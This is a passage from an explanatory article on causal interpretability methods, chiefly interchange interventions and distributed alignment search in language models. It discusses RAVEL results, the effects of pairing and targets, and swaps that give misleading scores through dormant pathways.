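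Testing on new inputs removes another part of that advantage. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for the carry in written addition. It used one set of problems to choose the best of three search runs, then tested the swap from that run, unchanged, on new problems. A swap counted as successful only if the model wrote exactly the predicted answer. The success rates were 3.1% and 9.4% on the first set and 1.6% and 12.5% on the new problems. The procedure is good, but success on the first set was too low for the new problems to reveal much of a drop.

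Low scores can also come from a strict scoring rule. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports a similar test on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using sums such as 47 + 28, which gives 75 with the carry and 65 without it. At one layer, the swap succeeded 46.3% of the time when the model could write any number and 71.3% when the researchers compared only the answers with and without the carry. The swap often moved the carry in the right direction, but the model wrote a number that was neither answer.

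### Why the search is limited to rotations

A rotation can't bend or stretch the space of activations, which limits the search's ability to produce spurious matches. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by allowing any reversible transformation, including nonlinear ones. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a transformation can make any network perfectly match any algorithm for the task.

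One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then identify the input completely, even in a random network, so a complicated enough transformation can compute what the causal model would do and put the result in a separate coordinate. A second assumption is that some activation produces each possible output, so the transformation can always turn the swapped coordinates into an activation that gives the predicted answer. In effect, the transformation solves the task and the network only passes on the answer.

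This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used curved transformations to reach over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on the matching task in randomly initialised networks. The first layer was also no longer the easiest to align. In language models with random weights, they reached 100% on a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect score.

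So a perfect score means little unless the test limits the transformation, for example to rotations. But a network may represent some concepts along curves that no rotation can isolate, so a concept that looks mixed under a rotation might be separate in a way the test can't detect. Comparisons between widths should at least apply the same limit to both networks, and to the random networks as well.

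### Changing a city's continent but not its language

A swap that changes the intended answer may also change others. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang et al., 2024) tests for this with questions about cities. Suppose the base prompt is about Nagoya and the source prompt is about Paris. If we replace Nagoya's "continent" coordinates with those from Paris, the model should place Nagoya in Europe but still say that people there speak Japanese. If it says they speak French, the coordinates contain more than the continent.

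In the version that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses, half of the pairs ask about the attribute that was swapped, and the other half about a different one. Doing nothing is the right response in the second half. These are the scores in percent for Gemma 2 2B, each at the layer where the method did best:

| Attribute | Whole vector swapped | Random directions | Distributed alignment search |
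|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62 | 62 | 85 |
| Country | 57 | 51 | 67 |
| Language | 56 | 55 | 70 |

Random directions score above 50% because they change almost nothing, which is correct when the question is about another attribute or when the two cities share the swapped attribute. The second case probably explains why continent has the highest score. Swapping the whole vector is not much better, presumably because it also brings over the other attributes.

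The learned directions close about 60% of the gap between the random score and a perfect score for continent, but only a third for country and language. The same method scored 100% on simpler tasks. Country and language are closely related, so a model may gain little from representing them separately. The test also uses combinations that no city has, such as a European city in Japan, and later layers may handle these badly even if the attributes are separate.

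The larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 83%, 64% and 70% on the same attributes, so there is no sign here that a bigger model keeps these concepts further apart. The search had more freedom in the larger model, which should have helped it, but the two models also differ in much more than width.

RAVEL requires each attribute to act independently, which is stricter than requiring it to have its own coordinates. In the two-neuron network, the rotated coordinates separate the inputs perfectly, but changing the first input affects the answer only if the second is true. This dependence follows from the definition of "and", so it isn't a sign of mixing. Researchers need the causal model to decide which effects a separated concept should have on the others.

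### What the pairs and the targets contribute

Counterfactual supervision in a frozen network specifies which source is paired with which base and what answer the network should give after the swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* varied the pairings and the target answers separately. The task used multiple-choice questions, such as what colour coconuts are, and the variable was the position of the correct option. If brown is the second option in the base question and the correct answer to the source question is the fourth option, a successful swap makes the model choose the label of the fourth option in the coconut question.

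The researchers used one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They either kept the benchmark's curated pairs or shuffled which source went with which base, without changing the inputs. As a target, they used either the correct counterfactual answer or the probabilities that the model itself gave to the four positions in the source question. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Pairs | Target from the model's own answers | Target from the correct answers |
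|---|---|---|
| Curated | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Shuffled | 89.9 | 90.1 |

Careful pairing raised the score by at most 1.3 points. Each of the 122 test pairs counts for 0.8 points, so this difference could be chance. The variety of sources mattered more. When the sources came from the same 108 questions as the bases, the score fell to 84.2%. Random pairs from all 383 available questions brought it back to 90.8%.

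This means the method takes much less work where it applies, but the evidence covers one task, one model and one layer. The position of the correct option also suits random pairing unusually well, because every question has one and, if the four positions are equally common, three quarters of random pairs differ in it. Curated pairs might help far more with rare features, which random pairs almost never combine, but the experiment doesn't test this.

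The search target made a clearer difference on science questions that the model sometimes got wrong. In cases where the model's answer to the source question was wrong, the swap transferred that answer 72.1% of the time after a search based on correct answers, and 85.9% after a search based on the model's own probabilities. A swap can only transfer what the network has computed, which may differ from the correct answer. The network's own outputs, including its mistakes, are therefore the better target for measuring how it represents a concept.

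### Swaps that give misleading scores

Swaps can produce activations that no ordinary input produces. In the two-neuron network, copying neuron 1 from (true, false) into (true, true) gives (0.94, 1.28), which none of the four inputs produces. The answer is still right, but only because the rest of this network is a simple sum. The later layers of a real network have learned to handle ordinary activations, so their response to other activations may reveal little about how the network normally works. The 2025 paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines this general problem.

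*Programmable Semantic Interventions* cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that a swap can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, while the feature it supposedly moves has no effect. A search can exploit this. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first outputs 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses its output. The second always outputs 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. So the network does not use the concept.

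We next swap the reading along the direction halfway between the two neurons, (0.71, 0.71), from an input with the concept (the source, at (1, 0)) into one without it (the base, at (−1, 0)). Their readings along this direction are 0.71 and −0.71. Replacing the base's reading with the source's moves the base to (0, 1). Neuron 2, which was inactive on both inputs, is now active, and the output changes. If it changes in the predicted way, the swap succeeds, and we would wrongly conclude that the network uses the concept.

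A wider layer can contain more neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, so the search may have more chances to find swaps that produce the expected output through neurons that don't normally track the concept. Testing on new inputs doesn't reveal the problem, because the swaps work on those too. Researchers can check whether the swapped activations resemble ordinary ones, and whether the neurons that produce the effect normally vary with the concept.

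Interchange intervention accuracy is informative only if we know the accuracy without any intervention, because some variables make any method look good. For example, one benchmark task uses sentences that mention two people and name one of them twice, and one of its variables is which name is repeated. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that swapping random directions in GPT-2 gave the predicted answer 99.4% of the time, and changing nothing gave it 100% of the time, because swapping this variable isn't supposed to change the answer.

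A swap can also work for one format and fail for another. The multiple-choice directions came from questions labeled with capital letters, and they worked perfectly when both questions had lowercase labels. But when the base question had digits and the source had capital letters, the model followed the swap less than half the time, although it answered 95% of digit-labeled questions correctly without a swap. When the source had digits and the base had capital letters, the swap worked more than 92% of the time. The directions evidently contain the position in both formats, but with digits the model also relies on something outside them, which tests using only capital letters would not have revealed.
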